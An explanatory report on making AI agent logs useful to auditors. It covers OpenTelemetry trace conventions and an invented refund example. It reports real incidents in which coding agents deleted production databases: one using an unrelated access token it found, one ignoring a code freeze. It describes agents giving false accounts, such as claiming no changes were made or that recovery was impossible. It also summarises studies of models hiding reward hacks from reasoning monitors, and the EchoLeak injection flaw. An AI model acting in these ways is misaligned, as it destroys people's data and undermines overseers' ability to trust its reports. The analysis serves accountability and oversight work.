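# Designing AI agent logs that auditors and regulators can use

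## What an agent's log records and what an auditor needs from it

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by calling other software to search files, send emails, book travel or move money. The software around the model keeps records as it runs. Engineers designed most of those records to find out why a run was slow or crashed. When an agent pays the wrong person or deletes the wrong file, an auditor needs the same records to determine whether the action broke a rule, and a court may need them to decide who bears the loss. Designing logs for these readers means working out what they need to find out before choosing which fields to store.

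### How an agent runs

The model at the centre of an agent only produces text. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK and US government AI institutes and several other bodies, describes the rest of the agent. The model has tools, which are external functions such as a web browser or a code executor, and it runs in a loop, making one decision after another. There is usually also a scaffold, the ordinary software that feeds text to the model, runs its tool calls and applies limits. The model's context is all the text that the scaffold supplies for a given step.

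In an invented example, a shop runs an agent that handles refunds. Under the shop's rules, the agent may refund up to €200 without approval. A customer asks for €1,950 back. The scaffold assembles the first context from the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt), the customer's message and a description of the available tools. The model outputs a tool call, which is a request to other software in a form that the scaffold can execute. This first call is to look up the customer's order. The scaffold runs the lookup, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The model then outputs a call to search for the shop's refund policy, and the search tool returns an outdated page that gives the limit as €2,000. The next tool call is for a refund of €1,950, which the payment software issues without any employee's approval.

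That run is short. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that runs usually range from a few calls to thousands of steps and sometimes include subagents.

Even a short run involves several systems, and each may keep its own log, as *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out. The company that runs an agent can in principle see all of its inputs and outputs, while a tool provider sees only the traffic that reaches its tool. In the refund case, the shop could recover the old policy page, but the payment company could recover only the transfer. The paper assesses three measures for overseeing agents: identifiers that mark an action as an agent's, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. It favours logs from both sides, because the running company's log helps explain the agent's behaviour and the tool provider's log gives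 a better view of the tool's effects. It stops short of calling for immediate adoption, partly because a detailed log of someone's agent can amount to a detailed log of that person.

### Traces and audit logs

Engineers usually look at a run as a trace, which OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, part of the documentation for a widely used tracing standard, defines as "the path of a request through your application". Tracing software stores that path as a tree of spans, each of which is one timed step with named fields called attributes. The refund trace might have one span for the whole run and, beneath it, a span for each model call and each tool call, with start and end times, the name of the tool and any error. Traces are meant for debugging, and OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* recommends tracing for finding the root cause of performance problems.

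Microsoft's *Delivery Guarantees of Dynamic Telemetry (and OpenTelemetry)*, a proposal published for comment, states that telemetry must always be lossy "when push comes to shove". Losing one trace does little harm to an engineer who has ten thousand similar ones, but an auditor looking into a single refund needs the trace of that refund. Tracing tools for agents may also have a setting, content capture, that determines whether a trace keeps the actual prompts, tool inputs and results or only facts about them. With content capture off, the trace of the refund would show that the agent fetched a policy page, but not what the page contained.

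An audit log records who did what to which data and when, and is kept as evidence. NIST, the US standards institute, includes "a record providing documentary evidence of specific events" among its glossary definitions of *audit log*. Evidence must meet stricter requirements than debugging data. ApeiroRA, a project that aims to bring audit logging to OpenTelemetry, lists long retention and a guarantee of completeness. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds a fixed structure and protection against undetected changes. It also criticises the common practice of tagging part of an ordinary log stream for compliance and treating the result as an audit record.

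An auditor needs the trace as well as an audit log, though. Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, its version of a NIST security control, requires each audit record to establish what type of event occurred, when, where, from what source, with what outcome, and who or what took part. An entry for the refund could meet every requirement by recording that a payment to this customer went through in the payment system at two in the afternoon, at the refund agent's request. Nothing in that entry would suggest that anything had gone wrong. The trace is more likely to contain the old policy page, but less likely than the audit log to still exist when someone asks for it.

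### Who reads the record

Internal auditors work for the organisation that uses the agent, and if a log puzzles them they can ask the engineer who built the scaffold. External auditors must reach an opinion from material that others give them. Six US companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The pledge is voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

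Market-surveillance officials work for public authorities that check products already on the market. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes such bodies as watching a whole industry, mainly through press reports and public disclosures, so a company's log may be their first inside view of that company. Under the EU AI Act, they deal with the provider, which develops an AI system and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Inspectors with a narrower remit, such as patient safety or data protection, may know their field thoroughly but have never seen a trace. Courts come last, often years later, and typically receive the log as an exhibit that opposing experts interpret differently.

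These readers do not all need the same document. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) argues that a log is evidence within an accountability procedure and cannot replace that procedure. According to the paper, developers need the full course of a run, including exceptions, while auditors need the origin of the data, the policy versions, the permissions and the decisions. It adds that a person affected by the action may need only the action, the authority behind it, the responsible organisation and a way to have it corrected. The paper therefore recommends a separate view for each role, linked to the same source record by a common identifier. That seems right for the refund agent too. The customer does not need a span tree, but an auditor could not check a simplified summary that had no link to the trace.

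### Which records separate one cause from another

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) is the most useful starting point for working out what an investigator needs. It draws on the study of aviation accidents, where investigators trace a pilot's error back to conditions in the cockpit, supervision and the airline's organisation. It proposes that an agent incident likewise comes at the end of a chain of causes, which are of three kinds.

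System factors are the training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt and scaffold that developers chose when building the agent. Contextual factors are specific to the run and include the wording of the task and the tools and information available to the agent. Cognitive errors are the causes closest to the harm, and occur when the agent fails to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice correctly. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe observable flaws in behaviour, without assuming that the agent has a human-like mind.

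The refund shows why the distinction matters. Its cause was contextual, because the agent relied on outdated information, which the paper's appendix lists among such causes. If the search tool had returned the current page, with its €200 limit, and the model had misread it, the cause would have been an error of understanding. If the model had asked for approval and a bug in the scaffold had dropped the request, the cause would have been a system factor. The payment company would record the same €1,950 transfer in all three cases, but the shop would need a different remedy for each: taking down the old web page, changing the model or its instructions, or fixing the scaffold's code.

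Ezell and colleagues match types of record to the types of cause that each can help identify. User prompts and outside information, such as web pages, can help identify only contextual causes. Logs from the scaffold's components can help identify only system factors. The model's responses, actions and reasoning text (the working that many models write before they answer or act) can help identify all three types. For the refund, the deciding record is the policy page exactly as the search tool returned it during the run. The live page on the shop's server is a poor substitute because somebody may have corrected it before the auditor arrives.

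Ezell and colleagues warn that an agent's reasoning text does not always match the process that produced the action. People may still be tempted to rely on it as evidence because anyone can read it. If the refund agent's reasoning contained the sentence "€1,950 is below the limit of €2,000", most readers would consider the matter closed. It is safer to treat that sentence as a lead and use the stored page to confirm it.

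They also want companies to record how the agent gained access to each tool, what data the tool returned, which errors occurred, and the tool's state before, during and after the interaction (the contents of a shopping cart, for instance). Some of this never appears in the agent's own activity log.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an email with hidden instructions make the assistant reveal private data. Working from public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could name plausible causes of every kind but could not choose between them. Copilot might have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a trusted user's request, or it might have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, they would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the reasoning text and the history of changes to Microsoft's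 defences.

This is also the paper's weak point. Its case study relies on public information, so it doesn't test the method on a full set of logs, and the three researchers matched records to causes using their own informed judgement. Logs may also be deleted before anyone asks for them. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing. If the shop kept no copy, the text could be gone by the time someone complained about the refund six weeks later. The paper also notes that regulators allowed to see confidential incident data can lack the expertise to analyse it.

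### Six audit questions

Ezell and colleagues want to know why an incident happened. An auditor must also establish whether the action was allowed and whether the record is sound enough to support a finding. These three tasks lead to six questions, which are this report's own criteria and have no official standing.

1. For whom, and with what permission, did the agent act?
2. What did it do, and to what?
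3. What information was it acting on?
4. Which rule applied, and did a check or a person approve the action?
5. What changed, and can it be undone?
6. Is the record complete and unaltered?

The agent's actions and its information come almost directly from Ezell and colleagues' activity logs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly asks developers to capture inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including how retrieved information influenced decisions. In the refund example, that influence fully explains the decision.

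It can be hard to tell from a log whose permission an agent was using, because it may act with the user's credentials, the developer's, or an account of its own. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve agents, therefore calls for tracking tools' authentication tokens, the digital keys under which software acts. If the refund agent shares one key with the shop's website and its accounts department, the payment company's log cannot show which of the three sent the money.

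*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a hypothetical teaching example about rules and approvals. A firm states that a person approves every external email. Its agent sends a document to a press address after a confirmation in the chat window, and the agent's log records that confirmation. However, the firm's policy requires a permission from a separate authorisation server, naming the recipient and the attachment, and the server's log contains no such permission. The confirmation in the chat is therefore not an authorisation, and one such email is enough to contradict the firm's claim. According to *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), the record of a human approval should state who approved, with what authority and on what information, what they decided and when, and any changes they made.

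The refund adds another difficulty because the rule in force set the limit at €200, while the rule in the agent's context set it at €2,000. A log entry that reads "policy check passed" would be correct under the agent's rule but wrong under the one in force, so an auditor needs the text or version of both.

Public documents about agents rarely discuss whether anyone can reverse an action. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public research papers, technical documents and similar sources on agents. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37 of them, a means of recovering from a wrong action in 2, and a way for people to challenge an action in 1. They chose sources rich in technical detail and counted only what was public, so the figures don't measure how many companies have unpublished recovery procedures. The figures do suggest that people who write about agents think much more about recording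 actions than about repairing them. For the refund, the record would need to include at least the state of the order and the payment before and after the refund, and whether the shop can still recall the money.

An auditor needs to know whether the entries in a log have been changed and whether any actions were never recorded. Engineers can protect a log with a hash chain, in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before it, so that a later change to an entry shows. A hash chain cannot reveal an action that was never logged. Zhao takes the distinction from financial auditing, where the standards separate occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event is in the record). To test completeness, Zhao compares the agent's log with a second record that the agent does not write and that every relevant action must reach. For the emails, this is the firm's mail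 gateway; for the refunds, it would be the payment company's ledger. If the ledger shows a refund that is missing from the agent's log, the log is incomplete, even if its hash chain is intact. To find that refund among thousands, the auditor needs both records to carry the same identifier for each payment, which the shop has to arrange before the agent starts work.

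## The PocketOS database deletion and the agent's own explanation

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings and payments for car rental firms. The founder and the cloud provider both published accounts within days. An auditor should give very little weight to the document that drew the most attention, a "confession" the agent wrote when the founder asked why it had deleted the database.

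### The deletion and the recovery

PocketOS's founder, Crane, posted an account the day after the deletion, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found that its login credentials did not match. According to Crane, the agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, which no one had asked it to do. A volume is the unit of disk storage in which Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, holds a customer's data.

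To delete a volume, the agent needed an access token, or digital key. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for everything else on Railway's API, through which other software sends Railway commands. The agent sent a single request containing the token, the command volumeDelete and the volume's identifier. Railway's software ran the command without asking for confirmation.

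The volume held the live production database that customers depended on, along with Railway's backups of that volume, so both were lost when it was deleted. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The newest backup he could still find was three months old.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendar entries and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he wrote, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that Railway's chief executive told him on Monday 27 April that the company had recovered it.

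### Where the accounts differ

Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, matches Crane's on the command, the token and the missing confirmation step. The two accounts differ on whether PocketOS could have used a less powerful token. Crane wrote that Railway tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token was effectively a master key. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including one that works only for a single project or a single environment within it, and says PocketOS's token had the widest scope available. He also concedes that Railway's steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest route gave PocketOS more access than the work required. Crane seems to have been wrong about environments but largely right about operations, since none of the ordinary tokens Abdelwahab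 lists is limited to one kind of operation, such as managing domains. In a reply to a critic, quoted in PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026), Crane accepted one fault of his own, "having a production key on our computer".

They also disagree about the backups. Crane believed they were gone, but Abdelwahab writes that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. A Railway spokesperson told Chandler that much of the delay arose because a support engineer thought a colleague was already working on the case (*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, 2026). If both statements are right, the data was recoverable all weekend while the customer was retyping bookings from emails.

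Railway's staff gave another customer a bleaker answer that month. After a deletion on 13 April, an employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made on Railway's website. On 1 May, Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that the API now also holds deleted volumes for 48 hours, so the same request today would leave time to undo the deletion.

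Later summaries add their own errors. In an article of 4 May, Chandler writes that PocketOS recovered from the three-month-old backup, but also quotes Railway's spokesperson on restoring the data. The AI-generated text of the OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, lists "significant data loss" and omits the recovery. The date also varies. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, counts Monday as two days after the incident, which would put the incident on Saturday, the day of Crane's post. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page gives Friday. A regulator relying only on such sources could easily give a wrong answer to the fifth audit question, what changed and whether anyone can undo it.

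Cursor's account of the incident is missing. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation on guardrails that can stop tool calls capable of destroying a production environment, but neither Crane nor Railway could tell from their own records whether those guardrails ran or examined this command.

### What each record could answer

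Neither Crane's post nor Railway's includes the full session transcript or Railway's log entry for the deletion. The table therefore lists what each record should be able to show, referring to the six audit questions by number.

| Record | Questions it helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's transcript of the session | 1 (where the token came from), 2 (the command), 3 (what the agent had read), 4 (its instructions and any request for approval) | Whether the data was really gone; whether the transcript is complete |
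| Railway's log | 1 (whose account), 2 (which action, where and when), part of 5 | That an agent sent the request, and why |
| Backups | 5 | Everything about the cause |
| Stripe, calendar and email records | 5 (which bookings were missing) and, for the restored database, 6 | Everything about the agent |
| The agent's later explanation | None on its own | All six, until another record confirms it |

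Railway's log is the only record of the deletion itself that neither PocketOS nor its agent controlled. According to Railway's documentation page *Audit Logs*, each entry records the type of event, the time, the project and environment, details of the change, and the actor, which can be a user, Railway's staff or Railway's own automated systems. An agent using a customer's token fits none of these well and would presumably appear as the user. The log could therefore show that someone using PocketOS's token deleted the volume, but an auditor would need the transcript to learn that it was Cursor.

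It might not last long enough either. The same page lists retention periods of 48 hours on the cheapest plans, 30 days on the next one up and 18 months for large companies. On the cheapest plans, an entry from Friday afternoon would have expired on Sunday afternoon, the day before Railway recovered the data.

After Crane restored the old backup, his newest customers were missing from PocketOS's database but remained in Stripe, which was still billing them. Comparing the two is a completeness test of the kind Zhao recommends, which uses a second record that the agent does not write. Nobody had planned to use the payment records this way, and they could show which customers were missing but not how that had happened.

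### The confession

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent began its reply with a rule against guessing, written in capitals and with an expletive. It then admitted that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, without checking whether the two environments shared the volume or reading Railway's documentation. It also admitted that it had run a destructive command nobody requested. "I violated every principle I was given," it wrote. Crane called the reply "the agent on the record, in writing".

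Investigators should be cautious about such a reply because of how it is produced. When a user later asks the agent what happened, the scaffold sends the model its standing instructions, whatever remains of the earlier session, and the question. The model generates an answer from that text as it would any other answer, without retrieving the computation that produced the delete command. It can describe the earlier steps correctly if they are still in the context, but so can anyone else who reads the transcript.

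Parts of the confession are therefore easy to check. A transcript would show whether anyone had asked for a deletion and whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation. The sentence about guessing is harder to check and matters more. Ezell and colleagues' scheme puts three possible causes in different categories. The agent may have mistaken the volume for a staging volume, which is an error of understanding. It may have known the volume was live and deleted it anyway, which is a bad choice. Or a file may have labelled the volume wrongly, which puts the cause in the agent's context. Only text from before the deletion could help an auditor tell these apart. If that text contains the assumption about staging, the auditor can cite it instead of the confession.

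The agent's admission of guilt also relies on a rule that may not apply. The rule it quotes forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requests them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and volumeDelete is not a git command. The agent stretched the rule by calling the deletion "far worse than a force push", a git operation that overwrites shared history. A reasonable auditor might well decide that the rule's purpose covered databases too, but they would need to read the rule itself to judge that, because the agent's admission doesn't settle it.

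Models are very willing to apologize. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* attributed the tone of the PocketOS reply to the same obsequiousness that consumer chatbots display. Demanding an apology can make this worse, because the demand is part of the text from which the model generates its answer.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) compares such explanations to confabulation, a term from neuropsychology for sincere but false accounts of one's own behaviour. Some patients with brain lesions confabulate, and so do healthy people. In a study by Nisbett and Wilson, subjects gave plausible reasons for their choices that were not the real ones. The paper suggests that language models may do something structurally similar, because they produce probable text without access to the causes that the text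 describes. An auditor can't use this analogy to estimate how often a model's explanation is wrong.

*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) measured one version of the problem in agents that write a diagnosis after each failed attempt at a task and read it before the next. The tasks came from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. In 16 of the 50 environments where the agent had failed at least once, it kept writing nearly the same diagnosis. None of the 121 diagnoses from those 16 environments mentioned the object the task was about. One agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. All 14 of its diagnoses were about a tomato and a microwave, although the simulation restated the correct task at the start of every attempt.

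The researchers then stopped asking the agent what had gone wrong and used a small program to copy the failed actions from the log into the prompt. Of the 156 new diagnoses, 134 named the right object. The new prompt also restated the task directly above the failures, which may account for part of the improvement. The 121 misses are weak evidence of how often a current agent would misdescribe a failure, because the original agents ran on GPT-3.5, a very old model by now, and Dixit and colleagues had chosen these 16 environments for their repeated diagnoses. GPT-4o mini, a somewhat newer model, named the right object every time. The misses do show that an agent can keep misdescribing a failure with the correct information in front of it, and that a plain extract from the log was more accurate than the agent's own account.

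### Replit, and an agent that was wrong about recovery

The PocketOS confession had a well-known predecessor. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was trying out an agent from the coding platform Replit when the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. When questioned, the agent said it had ignored the instruction and called its actions a catastrophic failure.

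The agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but he could, and he recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that backups existed and that users could restore a whole project with one click, as The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* reported. A user who trusted the agent might have given up on data that was still recoverable. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged what the agent told him.

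The agent also gave two explanations that are hard to reconcile. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes it as saying that it "panicked" because the database appeared empty, and also that it thought the command was safe because a database tool had reported no changes. If the database already looked empty before the agent ran the command, an investigator would want to know whether earlier queries had failed or something had already removed the data. The query results and the database's own records could settle that, whereas further questioning would mostly produce more apologies. According to Goedecke's *Do not yell at the language model*, Lemkin went as far as asking for a grovelling letter to Replit's support team. Goedecke thinks forcing a model to admit its mistakes is a bad idea in any case.

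### Dating a wipe from two records

Wisp, a firm that sells blogging software, reconstructed a deletion without asking the agent anything. Its *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, published in July 2026, describes how staff found their production database empty and worked backwards from the database itself.

The user table had three rows, all created after the suspected time of the incident, when customers logged back in and received new accounts. The database's internal statistics showed almost no deleted rows and marked the tables as newly created, so something had dropped and rebuilt whole tables rather than emptying them. The one group of tables that survived, with months of data, was also the only group that a tool called Prisma did not manage, which suggested a Prisma command was the cause. Wisp then ruled out its automated release system because the system's workflows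 contained no command that could have done this. It also searched its developers' machines for production passwords and found some in a leftover settings file, in a folder where an AI coding agent had been working.

The agent, Claude Code, had saved a transcript of every session on that machine, nearly 2,000 files. A search for dangerous Prisma commands found one session from the right period. In that session, the agent had run a comparison that requires Prisma to wipe and rebuild a scratch database, and had given the production database as the scratch one. The transcript recorded the command at 14:32:39. The first new user record was dated 14:33:51, 72 seconds later.

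Wisp calls the match certain. The 72-second interval alone would not justify that, because it shows only that the database was empty soon after the command ran. The argument is strong because the command also explains the rebuilt tables, the surviving group and the missing table in which Prisma keeps its own history. Still, Wisp was investigating itself and wrote up the results partly as marketing. It also calls the transcript immutable, but anyone with access to the developer's laptop could have edited the file. The transcript therefore fails the sixth audit question unless something outside the laptop supports it. The user record provides that support for the time of the command.

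The agent wrote that it was making read-only checks just before the command, and just after it wrote, "Prod is completely healthy. No changes made: all read-only." If Wisp's staff had read only these statements and not the command between them, they would have ruled out the agent as the cause.

### Reasoning text as evidence

The first of those sentences is at least a better kind of evidence than a confession. A model writes its reasoning text before the tool call and has that text in its context when it makes the call, so the reasoning may have influenced the action, which an explanation written afterwards could not have done. An auditor who wants to rely on reasoning text has to find out whether anyone can still read it and how far to believe it.

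A company that runs a downloadable model on its own machines can keep all of the model's reasoning, but a company that rents a model gets only what the provider returns, which may be the full text, a summary, an encrypted block or nothing. In *Raw chain-of-thought information disclosure vulnerability*, a complaint on Google's forum, a developer says Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro's detailed reasoning with a summary and did not document the change. The developer says Google supplied the original only when the model called a tool, and then only as an encrypted "thought signature".

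If a summary doesn't mention a risk, the auditor can't tell whether the risk was missing from the original reasoning or only from the summary. The shop with the refund agent could store an encrypted block for years and still need the provider's help to read it. A log should therefore state which form of the reasoning it holds, so that readers don't mistake a summary for the original.

Whether to believe the text depends on its faithfulness, meaning how well the written reasoning reflects the process that led to the action. In October 2026, Google published measurements from a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the run, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent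 Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The shortcuts were reward hacks, which are ways of scoring well in training without doing the task properly. Over the run, words associated with such hacks became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the drop. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reported a similar result in March 2025. Light pressure on the reasoning improved behaviour, but heavy pressure taught models to hide their intent while still misbehaving at a significant rate.

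Reasoning can also become unreadable when a model isn't concealing anything. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* describes a model that had to keep track of coin flips under a length penalty, and abbreviated its reasoning until readers could no longer tell what it was about. The paper's framework predicts trouble when a reward conflicts with the reasoning the task needs, and little trouble when the reward favors that reasoning or is unrelated to it. Auditors could use this framework if they knew which rewards a laboratory used, but few people outside the laboratory do.

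Many researchers would object that this makes reasoning text sound worse than it is. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, states that reading the reasoning of today's models has proven effective for detecting misbehaviour. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026), from Google DeepMind's alignment team, suggests this may be because models learn from human writing and so tend by default to reason in language that people can follow. Google's own bad run partly supports the objection, since even at its end the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts it took.

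The objection is right about monitoring, because a company that screens millions of runs benefits greatly from a method that catches most bad ones. But an auditor has one run to explain, and an admission in the agent's reasoning is much more useful for that than the absence of one. If PocketOS's agent had written before the deletion that the volume was probably staging, that would be good evidence of a mistaken assumption, especially if the transcript also contained whatever had suggested it. If its reasoning had mentioned no doubts, an auditor could conclude little from that.

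It is unclear how long even this much will hold. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper with contributors from several competing laboratories, called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity", and Guan and colleagues warn that changes in training or simply larger scale could weaken it. There are already signs of this. According to *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do much more than its predecessor without writing any reasoning, and has more control over what it writes. The same article quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing". The DeepMind team is also preparing for the possibility of losing it.

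A log that must still be useful to investigators in five years should therefore not rely on reasoning text for anything that another record could establish. For PocketOS, that means storing the file where the agent found the token, the response that showed the credential mismatch, and any description the agent had read of the volume. Explanations requested later are also worth keeping, because they sometimes point to a file or step that nobody had thought to check. They should be stored in a separate field, with the exact question and the time it was asked, so that later readers don't mistake an answer to an angry customer for a reason the agent had at the time.

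## OpenTelemetry and the tracing tools built for developers

A trace could record much of what an investigator would want from the PocketOS session, such as the file the agent read and the command it sent. What it does record depends on the software that writes it and on settings someone chose before the incident. A growing number of agents write traces in the OpenTelemetry format, which defines field names for AI systems. With the default settings, these traces show which steps an agent took and how long each one lasted, but almost nothing that would help an auditor decide whether a step was allowed.

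### The conventions and their status

OpenTelemetry's format can describe any kind of software, so the project publishes separate vocabularies, called semantic conventions, for web requests, databases and so on. The existing conventions were little use for AI because fields such as a web request's method don't apply to model calls. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, OpenTelemetry set up a group for generative AI in April 2024. The group started with single model calls and later took on agents, tool calls, captured content and quality evaluation.

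The conventions call the span for a whole run `invoke_agent`. Beneath it, `chat` spans record calls to the model and `execute_tool` spans record tool calls.

Every field on a span has a requirement level. Software that follows the conventions always fills in Required fields, and fills in Conditionally Required fields when a stated condition holds. It should normally fill in Recommended fields. It leaves Opt-In fields empty unless the user has asked for them.

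OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes only two fields Required on a chat span, the operation's name and the model's provider. The model's name is Conditionally Required. The numbers of input and output tokens (words or pieces of words) and the reason the model stopped writing are Recommended. The prompts, the model's replies, its standing instructions and the list of available tools are Opt-In. A tool span has one Required field, the operation's name, which should always be execute_tool. The tool's name is Recommended, and its arguments and result are Opt-In. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* makes the agent's name and version Conditionally Required on the invoke_agent span, when they are available.

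All of these names could still change because the conventions have the status "Development". In 2026 OpenTelemetry moved them out of its main collection into their own repository, which was created on 5 May and had 123 open issues within the month. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) dates the move to June and reports that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August. On 4 December, *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) reported that everything in the repository was still marked Development and advised developers not to build a dashboard they couldn't rename.

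One field seems to have changed its name already. The tables that OpenTelemetry published before the move list the count of tokens written to a cache under cache_creation, whereas Holloran's December guide lists it under cache_write. This count is unlikely to matter in a court case, but a more important field could be renamed too. Fngi (2026), in *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進*, warns that a dashboard that filters on a particular name can miss data after such a change without showing an error. An auditor searching two years of traces for one field name would have the same problem.

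Under OpenTelemetry's transition plan, software that uses version 1.36 of the conventions or older should keep writing the old field names until a user chooses the new ones. Two systems in the same organization could therefore both follow the rules and use different names for the same field. A trace can normally carry a schema URL that identifies which version of the conventions it uses, but in June the front page of the OpenTelemetry repository had only "TODO" where that URL should be.

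Companies are adopting the conventions even though they are unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, a post from May 2026, lists VS Code Copilot, OpenAI Codex and Claude Code as coding assistants that can export data through OpenTelemetry. In October, Anthropic added trace export to its Claude Platform as a public beta, as Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*. Auditors will therefore have to read traces written before the conventions were final, and should ask which version each system used.

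### The refund as a default trace

In the refund example, the agent paid €1,950 because an old policy page gave the limit as €2,000 instead of €200. The table shows the trace this run might leave under OpenTelemetry's default settings. The values are invented.

| Span | Duration | Tokens in / out | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| invoke_agent refund-agent | 8.5 s | | No error |
| chat | 1.8 s | 1,240 / 38 | Stopped to call a tool |
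| execute_tool look_up_order | 0.2 s | | No error |
| chat | 1.4 s | 1,510 / 31 | Stopped to call a tool |
| execute_tool search_policy | 0.3 s | | No error |
| chat | 2.1 s | 2,380 / 46 | Stopped to call a tool |
| execute_tool issue_refund | 0.9 s | | No error |
| chat | 1.6 s | 2,450 / 62 | Finished its answer |

The spans would also have start times and identifiers, and each chat span would name the model. An engineer could see from these that the third model call was the slowest, probably because its input had grown from 1,510 tokens to 2,380. The engineer could then subtract the 31 tokens the model had just written from that increase and work out that the policy search added about 840 tokens to the context. But an auditor couldn't tell from the token count whether the page gave the limit as €200 or €2,000.

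The refund amount is also missing, because it is an argument of the tool call. A correct refund of €150 would leave the same eight spans in the same order. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* states that the default data leaves out prompts and tool arguments and contains "only metadata like model names, token counts, and durations".

Recording no error was correct under the conventions. Software fills in the field error.type only if an operation ended in an error, and OpenTelemetry's examples are all technical failures: a timeout, an unknown host, an invalid security certificate and the web error code 500. The payment software received a valid request and sent the money, so it had no failure to report.

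Imoh (2026), in *What Is AI Observability?*, a guide for developers, points out that an AI feature can give wrong answers while every service it depends on reports success and the dashboards look healthy. An auditor who filtered the shop's traces for errors would find timeouts and broken connections, but not the €1,950 refund.

### The same run with content capture on

Content capture has four settings, according to Holloran. The default records no content, and the others record it on spans, on events (separate timed entries), or on both. A change of setting isn't retroactive, so if the shop switches capture on after a complaint, it will have the text of later refunds but not of this one.

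If capture had been on, the refund span would contain the arguments the agent sent, perhaps {"order": "48213", "amount": 1950, "currency": "EUR"}. The span for the policy search would contain the page as the tool returned it. The page would also appear in the input of the next model call, because the scaffold had added it to the context. Only this record would let an auditor tell whether the page was outdated or the model misread it. The auditor could then give much better answers to the second and third audit questions, what the agent did and what information it was acting on.

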